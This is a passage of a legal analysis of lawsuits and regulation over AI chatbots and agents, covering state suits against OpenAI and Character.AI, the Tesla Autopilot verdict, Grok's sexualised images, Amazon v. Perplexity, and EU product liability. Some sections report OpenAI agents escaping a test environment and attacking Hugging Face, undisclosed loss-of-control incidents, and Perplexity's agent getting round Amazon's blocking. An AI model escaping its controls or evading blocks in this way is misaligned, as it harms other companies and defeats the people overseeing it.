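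Google is a defendant in *Garcia* but not in Kentucky's suit. A deception claim fits Google badly because the safety statements in the complaint came from the start-up and its executives. The two founders are defendants because Kentucky alleges that they directed the conduct. Both live in California, so they may again object that an out-of-state court has no power over them.

According to Legal Reader, Character.AI told a local newspaper that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chats for American users under 18. Kentucky answers that children can still get in by entering a false birth date, and that the company could reverse a voluntary change at any time. An injunction would prevent a reversal, since Kentucky law allows a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation.

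The company's bankruptcy in October 2026 probably makes the injunction worth more than the fines. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits but generally lets a state keep enforcing its consumer laws. To collect money, Kentucky would have to seek payment alongside the other creditors.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

In May, Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) predicted a wave of enforcement. Florida sued OpenAI less than a month later. In its complaint, the state challenges the slogan "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". It also challenges Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business.

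The slogan about teenagers is the best target, because Florida can test it against OpenAI's records. If they show that the default settings often failed teenagers, the state can prove that the slogan was misleading. "Core to our mission" is closer to puffery. The advertisements may be easier to prove misleading, since the state says they never mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes, though they seem trivial next to the complaint's allegations about mass shootings. Florida's evidence of those mistakes is weaker. It cites a study that found errors in around 45 per cent of answers, but the study tested several chatbots on the news, which is a poor guide to their usefulness on a farm.

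In one of its four consumer protection claims, Florida alleges that OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without the parental consent that federal law requires, and that this is an unfair practice under Florida law. The state expressly disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

Florida blames Altman personally, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and released GPT-4o without enough safety review. Florida's statute allows claims against company officers who directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices, according to theinnovationattorney's newsletter post *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. The fraud claim, however, names only the companies.

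The public nuisance claim is the most ambitious. It targets conduct that interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as public health, and Florida wants the court to find that marketing and distributing ChatGPT in the state is a nuisance in itself. States and counties used the same theory against opioid makers with mixed results. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson at trial, but the state's Supreme Court threw out the judgment in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of products.

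### Eight suits on one day

OpenAI disclosed in June that it was cooperating with an investigation by several attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, a coalition led by the Iowa Attorney General demanded that OpenAI keep its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests behind the hack until it could run them safely.

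On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states have the same outside lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, including its age rating for the app and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

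Some of the states' language goes well beyond advertising. Idaho blames OpenAI for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). That accusation may help with publicity, but it will be of little use to a judge deciding whether a slogan misled parents in Idaho.

The remedies don't always fit the deception claim. A company can cure a misleading statement by correcting it, so OpenAI could stop calling ChatGPT safe, add a prominent warning and leave the product as it was. To get the product changed, the states need to prove unfairness. Under the test that Florida quotes, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by its benefits. The states would then have to show harm again, though across all users. Xinhua's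 *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict self-improving AI models unless the models are shown to share human values. It is hard to see how a false statement about teenagers' safety could justify such an order.

In August OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, and all of the states' examples may predate it. An improvement doesn't erase penalties for earlier violations, but it weakens the case for an injunction, which is meant to stop conduct that is continuing or likely to return. The states reply that the new version may be no safer. A few days before the suits, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended.

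OpenAI also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The complaints are mostly about a small group that uses it for hours, and the average is little guide to that group's use. These figures are still relevant to unfairness, because the court has to weigh the benefits to everyone else.

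### California and the escaped agents

California sued OpenAI over its statements about research. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while leaving out safeguards that it builds into released products. In July hundreds of its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

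Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. The gap is good evidence of deception if the public statements implied that 27 was the full number. It is much weaker evidence if OpenAI presented the 27 as examples, or if the other incidents were too minor to matter.

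Consumer protection law is an awkward fit for these facts because the victim was another company and the models were not on sale. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets. California's Unfair Competition Law can still apply to OpenAI's public statements, because the state's attorney general does not need to show that a consumer lost money. Public nuisance covers the danger itself if the court accepts that an attack on one company threatened the wider community.

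The size of the penalty is nearly impossible to predict. If a judge treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum for the two defendants would be $400,000. If the judge counted a violation for each of a million Californians who had seen a misleading statement, it would be $5 billion. (The million is an invented figure.)

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI objected that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a fair point about the risk that agents escape, but a poor answer to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own testing.

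### A suit to stop new models

Four days before California sued, a group of non-profits made a much larger demand under the same statute. The consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They allege that the companies cannot prevent their AI from causing "catastrophic" harm, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

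A product liability claim would not help these organisations, because no model has injured them. California's Unfair Competition Law is more flexible. It bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and the word "unlawful" lets a claimant treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. The groups say that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance in similar terms, so the groups seem to be borrowing nuisance law. Private claimants under the statute can win an injunction or the return of their money, but not damages or penalties.

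The groups still have to satisfy the 2004 rule that a private claimant must have lost money or property. They say that the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from planned work. California's Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument, known as diversion-of-resources standing, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The court required the spending to respond to a threat to the organisation's existing mission and to be separate from the cost of the lawsuit. Federal courts are stricter, which is a good reason to sue in a state court. In a 2024 case about the abortion pill, the US Supreme Court held that a group cannot "spend its way into standing".

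The argument suits some claimants better than others. An organisation founded to deal with AI risk diverts little by spending time on AI risk, since that is its planned work. Public Citizen campaigns on many subjects, so it can more easily name a project it put off. The groups also have to connect the resources they diverted to each defendant. Hours spent responding to the Hugging Face attack support a claim against OpenAI but do not obviously support one against Meta.

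Proving that future models will cause harm is harder. The groups rely on recent cyberattacks by AI agents and on the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the defendants, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. His estimate weakens any argument that the danger is imaginary, but it is a forecast about the whole technology over many years. The judge would need evidence that a particular company's next model will probably break a particular law.

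The remedy is probably the weakest part of the case. California courts can decline to hear an Unfair Competition Law case if it would require them to set complex economic policy or do a regulator's work. A judge who froze the development of new models would have to decide what counts as a new model and when the companies could start again, with no statutory safety standard to apply. The order would also leave other developers free to continue, including those in China.

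The groups can reply that courts often stop dangerous activity before anyone is hurt, and that deferring to a regulator makes little sense when no regulator can halt a model. I expect a court would prefer a narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking abilities without proper isolation, which the Iowa-led coalition had already demanded from OpenAI.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and consumers cannot sue under it. The FTC's AI cases have mostly been against application companies that exaggerated what their products could do. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate. The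 FTC said that independent testing had put the figure at 53 per cent, and in 2025 it ordered the company to stop making claims it could not support. An accuracy figure is easier to disprove than a statement that a chatbot is safe.

The FTC can also use the unfairness half of its statute against a deployer. In December 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. It alleged that staff had followed, searched and accused customers because of false matches, and that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The software's suppliers were not defendants. A deception claim would have required a defendant who had made a misleading statement, but the FTC could bring an unfairness claim against Rite Aid as the company that had set up the system in its shops.

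A change of government can undo this kind of enforcement. In 2024 the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. It had opened an inquiry that September into companion chatbots from seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and many states can, so state attorneys general have more power to punish a chatbot company quickly, even though the FTC covers the whole country.

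### Consumer authorities in Italy and Australia

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in June 2025, objecting that it did not warn users clearly and immediately enough that its chatbot could make things up. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding promises to improve its warnings. It did not need to show that the chatbot had said something false about anyone or that a user had suffered a loss. Clearer warnings also help the developer against defamation claims, because they strengthen the defence that worked for OpenAI in *Walters*.

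In October 2025, Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft's Australian subsidiary and its American parent over how they presented a price increase to customers. Microsoft had added its Copilot AI assistant to personal Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the annual price of one plan from A$109 to A$159. The regulator alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers to accept the increase or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper plan that lacked Copilot. Customers could find that plan only by starting to cancel. The claim does not depend on how well Copilot works. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds in November 2025.

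### The industry's objections

OpenAI's general response to the October suits is that it wants to work with states on AI policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This complaint has some force, because eight states suing one company over an industry-wide problem leave its competitors free to carry on, and separate state judges could issue conflicting orders. Privacy campaigners reply that "No law has an AI exemption", as EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* puts it. This seems right for deception claims, since a company that must tell the truth about a car or a face cream can reasonably be expected to do so about a chatbot. It is less persuasive for nuisance claims, where a court would have to decide how much risk a company may impose on the public.

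A second objection is that these suits may discourage disclosure. A company that publishes safety policies and incident reports gives attorneys general more statements to attack than one that publishes nothing. California's comparison of 80 incidents with 27 could lead other laboratories to disclose none. States can answer that silence about a serious danger may be deceptive too, and Kentucky pleads several omissions of this kind. But proving that a company should have mentioned something is usually harder than proving that it said something false. A legal duty to publish would deal with the problem better than more lawsuits.

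The states' motives are also open to question. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight October suits came from Republican attorneys general, and that 42 attorneys general had joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. Private lawyers from Keller Postman signed Florida's complaint alongside the state's own staff, as did lawyers from Motley Rice in Kentucky. States often pay such firms a share of the money recovered, which gives the firms a reason to prefer a rich defendant, although the attorney general still decides whether to sue.

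*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) compares the suits to those that nearly every state brought against cigarette makers in the 1990s. In both, the states contrast a company's public reassurances with what it knew. But the tobacco states had decades of research showing that smoking kills, and nobody has comparable evidence on whether chatbots leave teenagers worse off overall. The states can seek penalties for a misleading slogan without such evidence, but they will need it to prove that ChatGPT itself is an unfair product.

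## Naming more than one defendant

A state that wants penalties can sue one company and ignore the rest of the industry, but an injured person who wants compensation has to choose defendants more carefully. Many courts divide the damages among everyone who contributed to the injury, including people who aren't in the case, and the claimant may never collect the share of anyone who can't pay.

### Dividing the bill for a Tesla crash

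On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car crossed an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, but then pressed the accelerator to exceed the speed limit. Expert Institute explains that this disabled the cruise control's braking.

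Tesla usually blamed the driver in such cases. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this defence worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides v. Tesla* was the first case whose victim was outside the car. The judge sent it to a jury because reasonable jurors could find Autopilot defectively designed. McGee had already settled and took no part in the trial, according to *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*. Tesla refused an offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reports.

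In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's parents | $59,000,000 |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70,000,000 |
| Total compensatory damages | $129,000,000 |
| McGee's 67 per cent | $86,430,000 |
| Tesla's 33 per cent | $42,570,000 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200,000,000 |
| Tesla's total bill | $242,570,000 |

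Since 2006 Florida has generally made each party pay only its own share of compensatory damages, and a jury can assign a share of the fault to someone who is not on trial. Tesla therefore still gained by blaming McGee after he had settled, because each percentage point of fault that moved from Tesla to him saved the company $1.29 million.

If the claimants had sued only McGee, he could have blamed Tesla in the same way. With the same percentages of fault, he would have owed $86.43 million, but few drivers have that much money or insurance, and Florida doesn't require most drivers to insure against injuring other people. If his policy had covered $1 million (an invented figure), the insurer would have paid less than one per cent of the $129 million, and the claimants would have had to pursue his personal assets for more. They also would have had no claim to the $200 million the jury awarded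 to punish Tesla.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the award against Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

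That limit would matter only if the court measured it against Tesla's own share, $42.57 million. Three times that share is about $128 million, which would cut Tesla's total to about $170 million. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, so the award would stand. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

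### Who bears a missing share

Other states divide damages among defendants differently. Suppose the patient in the clinic example wins $2,000,000, made up of $1,200,000 for medical costs and lost pay and $800,000 for pain. The jury assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the start-up, 30 per cent to the laboratory and 10 per cent to the clinic. The start-up is bankrupt and pays nothing.

| Rule | What the patient collects |
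|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share, as in Florida | $800,000 |
| Each can owe all the financial losses but only its own share of the pain, as in California | $1,520,000 |
| Each can owe the whole sum | $2,000,000 |

The patient bears the cost of the start-up's bankruptcy under the first rule, and the laboratory and the clinic bear it under the last. Where any defendant can be made to pay all the damages, the patient's lawyer can sue one rich company and leave it to recover from the others. In Florida the lawyer has to sue everyone who has money, because the jury can assign a share of the fault to a company that wasn't sued, and nobody will pay that share.

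In 1997 a California appeals court recognised an exception that favours product claims. It held that companies in the chain that supplied one defective product can each owe all the damages for pain as well. If the patient proves strict liability against both the start-up and the laboratory, she can collect the full $2,000,000. With negligence claims against the same two companies, she would collect $1,520,000.

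The rules change again when the other wrongdoer is a criminal. Florida's Supreme Court held in 1997 that a careless business could not reduce the compensation it owed by assigning part of the fault to a gunman who had shot a customer. A 2023 statute changed that for property owners, but it does not mention software companies. OpenAI might therefore have to pay the whole award if it lost the Florida State University case, although the gunman's part in the attack was far worse than McGee's part in the crash. California juries can assign a share of the fault to a criminal, so OpenAI can ask the jury in the Adams case to put most of it on Adams's son.

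### Grok's images: the user or the tool-maker

Around the start of 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress women in ordinary photographs, and its account posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York in January, pleading defective design and public nuisance. A woman in South Carolina filed a proposed class action against xAI in California the same month.

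A user also chose the photograph and typed the request for each image. A claim against that user is simpler, because the victim doesn't have to prove that Grok is a product or that its design was defective. Since 2022 a federal statute has let people sue anyone who shares an intimate image of them without consent and recover up to $150,000 without proving a loss. Congress wrote it before image generators became common, so a user can argue that a body drawn by software is not an image of the victim. Several states have statutes written for deepfakes, which avoid that argument.

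The victim may struggle to identify the user and collect damages. Many accounts on X are anonymous, so she would first have to sue an unnamed person and ask a judge to order X to identify the account holder, who may live abroad or have no money. Winning would affect only that user, and others could make the same image unless xAI blocked it. In mid-January, xAI announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Federal evidence rules bar the victim from using this later fix to prove that the earlier design was defective, but she can use it in response if xAI argues that no such safeguard was practical.

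xAI can reply that its terms prohibited this use and that the users, like McGee, caused the harm. American product law generally expects makers to guard against misuse they can foresee, and in 2025 xAI had advertised a "spicy" setting for Grok's video generator, so it will struggle to call sexual requests a surprise. Its argument is better where a user made an image privately and posted it somewhere else. When Grok's own account posted the image, a claimant can argue that xAI published it, much as the Hamburg judges reasoned about Grok's list of state-funded organisations.

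In a suit filed in California in March 2026, three young people from Tennessee allege that someone used Grok's technology to turn their photographs into sexual images of children. Some of the images allegedly came from another company's mobile app that relied on Grok models. The claimants still sued xAI, arguing that such an app has to use xAI's servers. This gives xAI more control than a developer that releases a model for anyone to download, because xAI could refuse a request or cut off the app.

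### Who gains access when an agent acts

In the Grok cases, a claimant can argue that both the user and the company did something wrong. The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a court to decide who accessed a computer. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that a claimant must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without permission, obtained information from it and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

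Amazon brought that claim against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops on a user's instructions. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. According to Techdirt, Perplexity did not, and got around Amazon's blocking by leaving out the text that would have identified the assistant. In March 2026 a trial judge barred the assistant from Amazon accounts.

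The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and held that the shopper was the one gaining access. A parallel claim under California law failed for the same reason. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

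The ruling leaves Amazon with an unattractive defendant, its own customer. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports the judges' concern that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Yet their reasoning makes the user the person whose access counts under the statute. A shopper who logs in to their own account usually has permission, so perhaps nobody broke it. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, but enforcing them would mean suing or banning its customers. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including tort.

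In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman suggests that courts will now look more closely at what a software provider does to help its users, and that at some undefined point the provider will become the one acting. A likely example is an agent that browses from its maker's servers. Because the maker's computers would contact the website, a judge could find that the maker gained access even though the user gave the instruction. If courts reason this way, a company can change who is responsible under the hacking statute by moving the program from its servers to the customer's laptop.

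The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own test, not acting for a customer, so OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the person who gained access. But the statute requires intent, and Techdirt reports a general view that charges are unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in. A negligence claim fits these facts better, because Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI isolated its test carelessly and that this caused the loss.

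### Chief executives

Sam Altman is a personal defendant in the Raine, Winters and Florida suits. A chief executive isn't liable for a company's wrongs merely because he or she runs it. The claimant has to show that the executive took part in the wrong or directed it, which is why these complaints allege that Altman personally cut short safety work on GPT-4o. If a jury found that the release was careless but that other managers had made the decision, OpenAI would be liable but Altman would not.

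Suing Altman as well as OpenAI adds little to what a claimant can recover while OpenAI can pay, since companies commonly promise to cover their executives' legal bills and many judgments against them. It may add pressure, because an executive who is sued has to answer the allegations personally. The company's lawyers can also seek an early dismissal for him, which takes up the claimant's time.

The founders of a failing start-up, such as Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas in *Garcia*, can be more than symbolic defendants. Google's deal with Character Technologies reportedly earned Shazeer hundreds of millions of dollars. When the company's own money ran short, the founders became another possible source of damages.

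### Arbitration, jurisdiction and indemnities

Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator in Maryland, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its AI-assisted Bing search had mixed him up with Jeffrey Battle, who had gone to prison for conspiring to wage war against the United States. He had accepted Microsoft's services agreement, which sends disputes to arbitration, and in October 2024 the judge in *Battle v. Microsoft* ordered him to arbitrate. His claim moved to a private process that sets no precedent, while Mark Walters and Robby Starbuck both got public rulings on similar complaints.

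Terms of service can also limit how much a claimant recovers. At a US Senate hearing where Garcia (2025) also testified, a mother from Texas said Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration under terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which limited the company's liability to $100. Families can argue that a minor may cancel such a contract.

Companies can also contest where they are sued. In the United States, a company can be sued on any claim in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. In any other state, the claim must arise from or relate to what the company did there. This requirement is a small obstacle to suing a chatbot company with thousands of local users, since the Supreme Court held in 2021 that Ford could be sued in Montana and Minnesota over accidents there involving its cars. It is a larger obstacle to suing a developer that only sold its model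 to an application company. In 2011 the Court held that a worker injured by a machine in New Jersey could not sue its British maker there, because the maker had sold the machine through an American distributor and had not targeted the state.

xAI responded to St. Clair's New York suit by suing her in Texas, alleging that X's terms required her to bring the dispute there. A person harmed by an image who has never had an X account would not face such a clause.

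An indemnity is a promise by one party to a contract to cover the other's legal liability. The claimant can still sue either party, but the indemnity can shift the cost between them afterwards. A laboratory might license its model to the clinic's start-up on the condition that the start-up pays for any injury claim. The patient could still sue the laboratory and collect from it, and the laboratory would then claim the money back from the start-up. If the start-up had no money, the laboratory would bear the loss. Several large AI companies instead promise to defend their business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but these promises generally don't cover physical injury.

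Indemnities can weaken the effect of the choice of claim, because the company held liable may not be the one that pays. A court may hold an employer liable for a biased hiring tool while the vendor pays under an indemnity, or hold the vendor liable while the employer pays. Contracts between companies are usually private, so the claimant often cannot know who will finally pay.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

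Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It was losing $8–9 million a month in August and had spent $56.1 million on computing power in the first eight months of the year, so the lawsuits were only part of the trouble.

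The filing automatically paused private lawsuits against the company. A family with an injury claim has to register it with the bankruptcy court by a deadline, and can normally have a jury trial in an ordinary federal court only if a judge lets the case continue. If the family wins, it becomes an unsecured creditor. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, the lawyers running the bankruptcy and some employees are paid first, and the family shares what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors.

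The company meanwhile auctioned its business. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other value, and that Disney will pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The winning bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

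The two bids therefore bring in about $44.7 million, against more than $50 million of debt. Much of the money may be gone before any family is paid. At August's rate, the company would lose more than $20 million between its filing and the planned completion of the sales on 31 December. For illustration, the table assumes that $20 million remains for unsecured creditors and that the company owes them $50 million besides the injury claims.

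| Families who each win $10 million | Total unsecured debt | What each family receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000,000 | $3,330,000 |
| 10 | $150,000,000 | $1,330,000 |

The company's liability insurance, if it had any, could matter more than the sale, because families can often ask permission to pursue the insurer's money. In a case about talc in cosmetics, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware noted that the bankrupt companies had sold their businesses and held only the sale proceeds, insurance and legal claims against others.

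The company is selling its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People injured by the old app will generally have to claim against what remains of the old company, even though the new owner runs the same chatbots. But the new owner answers for its own conduct after the sale, and some older claims may survive. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy sale could not bar claims by drivers the company had never told about a dangerous ignition switch. A teenager whose parents have not yet discovered what happened in the chats could make a similar argument.

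The sale also affects evidence. The company says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts to the buyer, which protects the children's privacy. But the chats are the main evidence in any suit over a child's injury, so families need a judge to order someone to preserve them. The attorneys general estimate that 2.1 million American accounts belong to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

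Garcia's decision to name Google now looks far-sighted. Google, Character Technologies and the founders agreed to settle with several families in January, according to Fortune (2026) and eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*. The terms are confidential, so outsiders don't know who paid. Character Technologies went bankrupt nine months later. Any family the company still owes would now be one of its creditors, but the bankruptcy doesn't threaten any money Google promised.

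Families with later claims can still sue Google and the founders, because the pause on lawsuits normally protects only the bankrupt company. They can also keep those claims when the bankruptcy ends. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in the bankruptcy of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, that a court could not free the company's owners from lawsuits without the claimants' consent. But if Character Technologies promised to cover the founders' or Google's legal bills, the founders or Google can argue that a suit against them is really a suit against the bankrupt company and ask the court to pause it too.

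A family can collect from a rich defendant only if that defendant is liable, and in Florida each defendant pays only its own share. If a jury assigned 70 per cent of a $10 million loss to Character Technologies and 30 per cent to Google, the family would collect $3 million from Google and a fraction of the other $7 million from the bankruptcy. The claim that Google supplied a component may also weaken over time. Character.AI's chief executive wrote in a court declaration that the company had cut costs by switching from developing its own models to adapting openly available ones. A teenager hurt while talking to one of the newer models may find that nothing in it came from Google, and its original developer may never have dealt with Character.AI.

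## Checking whether a statute names the responsible party

A legislature can settle in advance much of what the Character.AI families have to argue case by case. From 9 December 2026, European product law will list the companies that must pay when a defective AI model injures someone, including the maker of a model built into another company's app. A lawyer needs to check early whether a statute already names the defendant. The table shows the main laws and proposals as of 5 December 2026.

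| Law or proposal | Status | Whom it makes responsible | What it leaves to other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products launched after 8 December 2026 | The manufacturer, makers of components, and a list of substitutes | Reputation, discrimination, privacy, purely financial loss |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Whoever was at fault under national law | Everything, since it never became law |
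| British self-driving vehicle acts (2018 and 2024) | 2018 act in force; 2024 act coming in by stages | The vehicle's insurer, and an authorised company | The insurer's claim against the maker |
| India's Consumer Protection Act (2019) | In force | Manufacturer, seller and service provider | Free services, commercial loss |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Every element of the claim itself |
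| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | The operator of a companion chatbot | Claims against the model's developer |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Due to apply from January 2027 | Developers and deployers | The discrimination claim itself |
| AI LEAD Act | US Senate bill | Developers and deployers | State claims it does not replace |
| SAFE AI Act | US discussion draft | Developers | Probably harm to the system's own user |

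### The EU's list of liable companies

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. Like the old law, it lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving carelessness. The definition of a product now includes software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. American judges are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

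The claimant starts with the manufacturer, which can be any company that puts its own name on the product. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built the component into the product or agreed to its inclusion. If either company is based outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the company's authorised representative in Europe. If neither exists, the claimant can sue the firm that stores and ships the product. A distributor is liable only if nobody can identify any of these companies in Europe and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule can apply to an online marketplace that looks to consumers like the seller.

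This order suits physical goods better than chatbots. An American company that runs a chatbot from its own servers may have no importer, and nobody warehouses the product. If the company also has no authorised representative, it may be the only party a European user can sue. European regulators have found it hard to collect money from companies with no assets in Europe.

If the clinic example took place in Europe, the start-up would be the manufacturer and the laboratory would be the maker of a component. The laboratory has a defence if the fault lay in the start-up's design or in instructions the start-up gave it, so it would probably not be liable for a missing age check. If the clinic's manager only switched on a setting that the start-up had supplied, the change was arguably within the start-up's control and the start-up stays liable. If the clinic hired a programmer to remove the block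 on medical questions, it may have made a "substantial modification" and become a manufacturer. A clinic that put its own name on the assistant could be a manufacturer without changing anything.

Under the directive, each liable company can also owe the whole sum, and a company cannot reduce what it owes the victim because a third party contributed to the damage. Tesla would therefore have owed all $129 million of the compensation in the Key Largo case, not 33 per cent of it, and would have had to recover his part from George McGee. However, European courts usually award much less for grief and pain, and the directive provides no punitive damages. Contracts cannot limit what the victim recovers, so a term capping liability at $100 would fail.

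A company that has paid can recover from the others under national law, with one exception. A manufacturer cannot recover from a software supplier that was a small enterprise when it sold the component if the manufacturer had agreed not to pursue it. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the German and Slovak drafts left this exception out, and Germany's government said that ordinary contract law already achieves the same result.

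### Which harms count

Under the directive, people can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and for the loss or corruption of private data. The old law's €500 deductible for property damage disappears (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The directive does not cover a ruined reputation, a rejected job application or money lost without any injury or damage. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand to act for customers will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but the customer can't claim under the directive if the agent only loses money.

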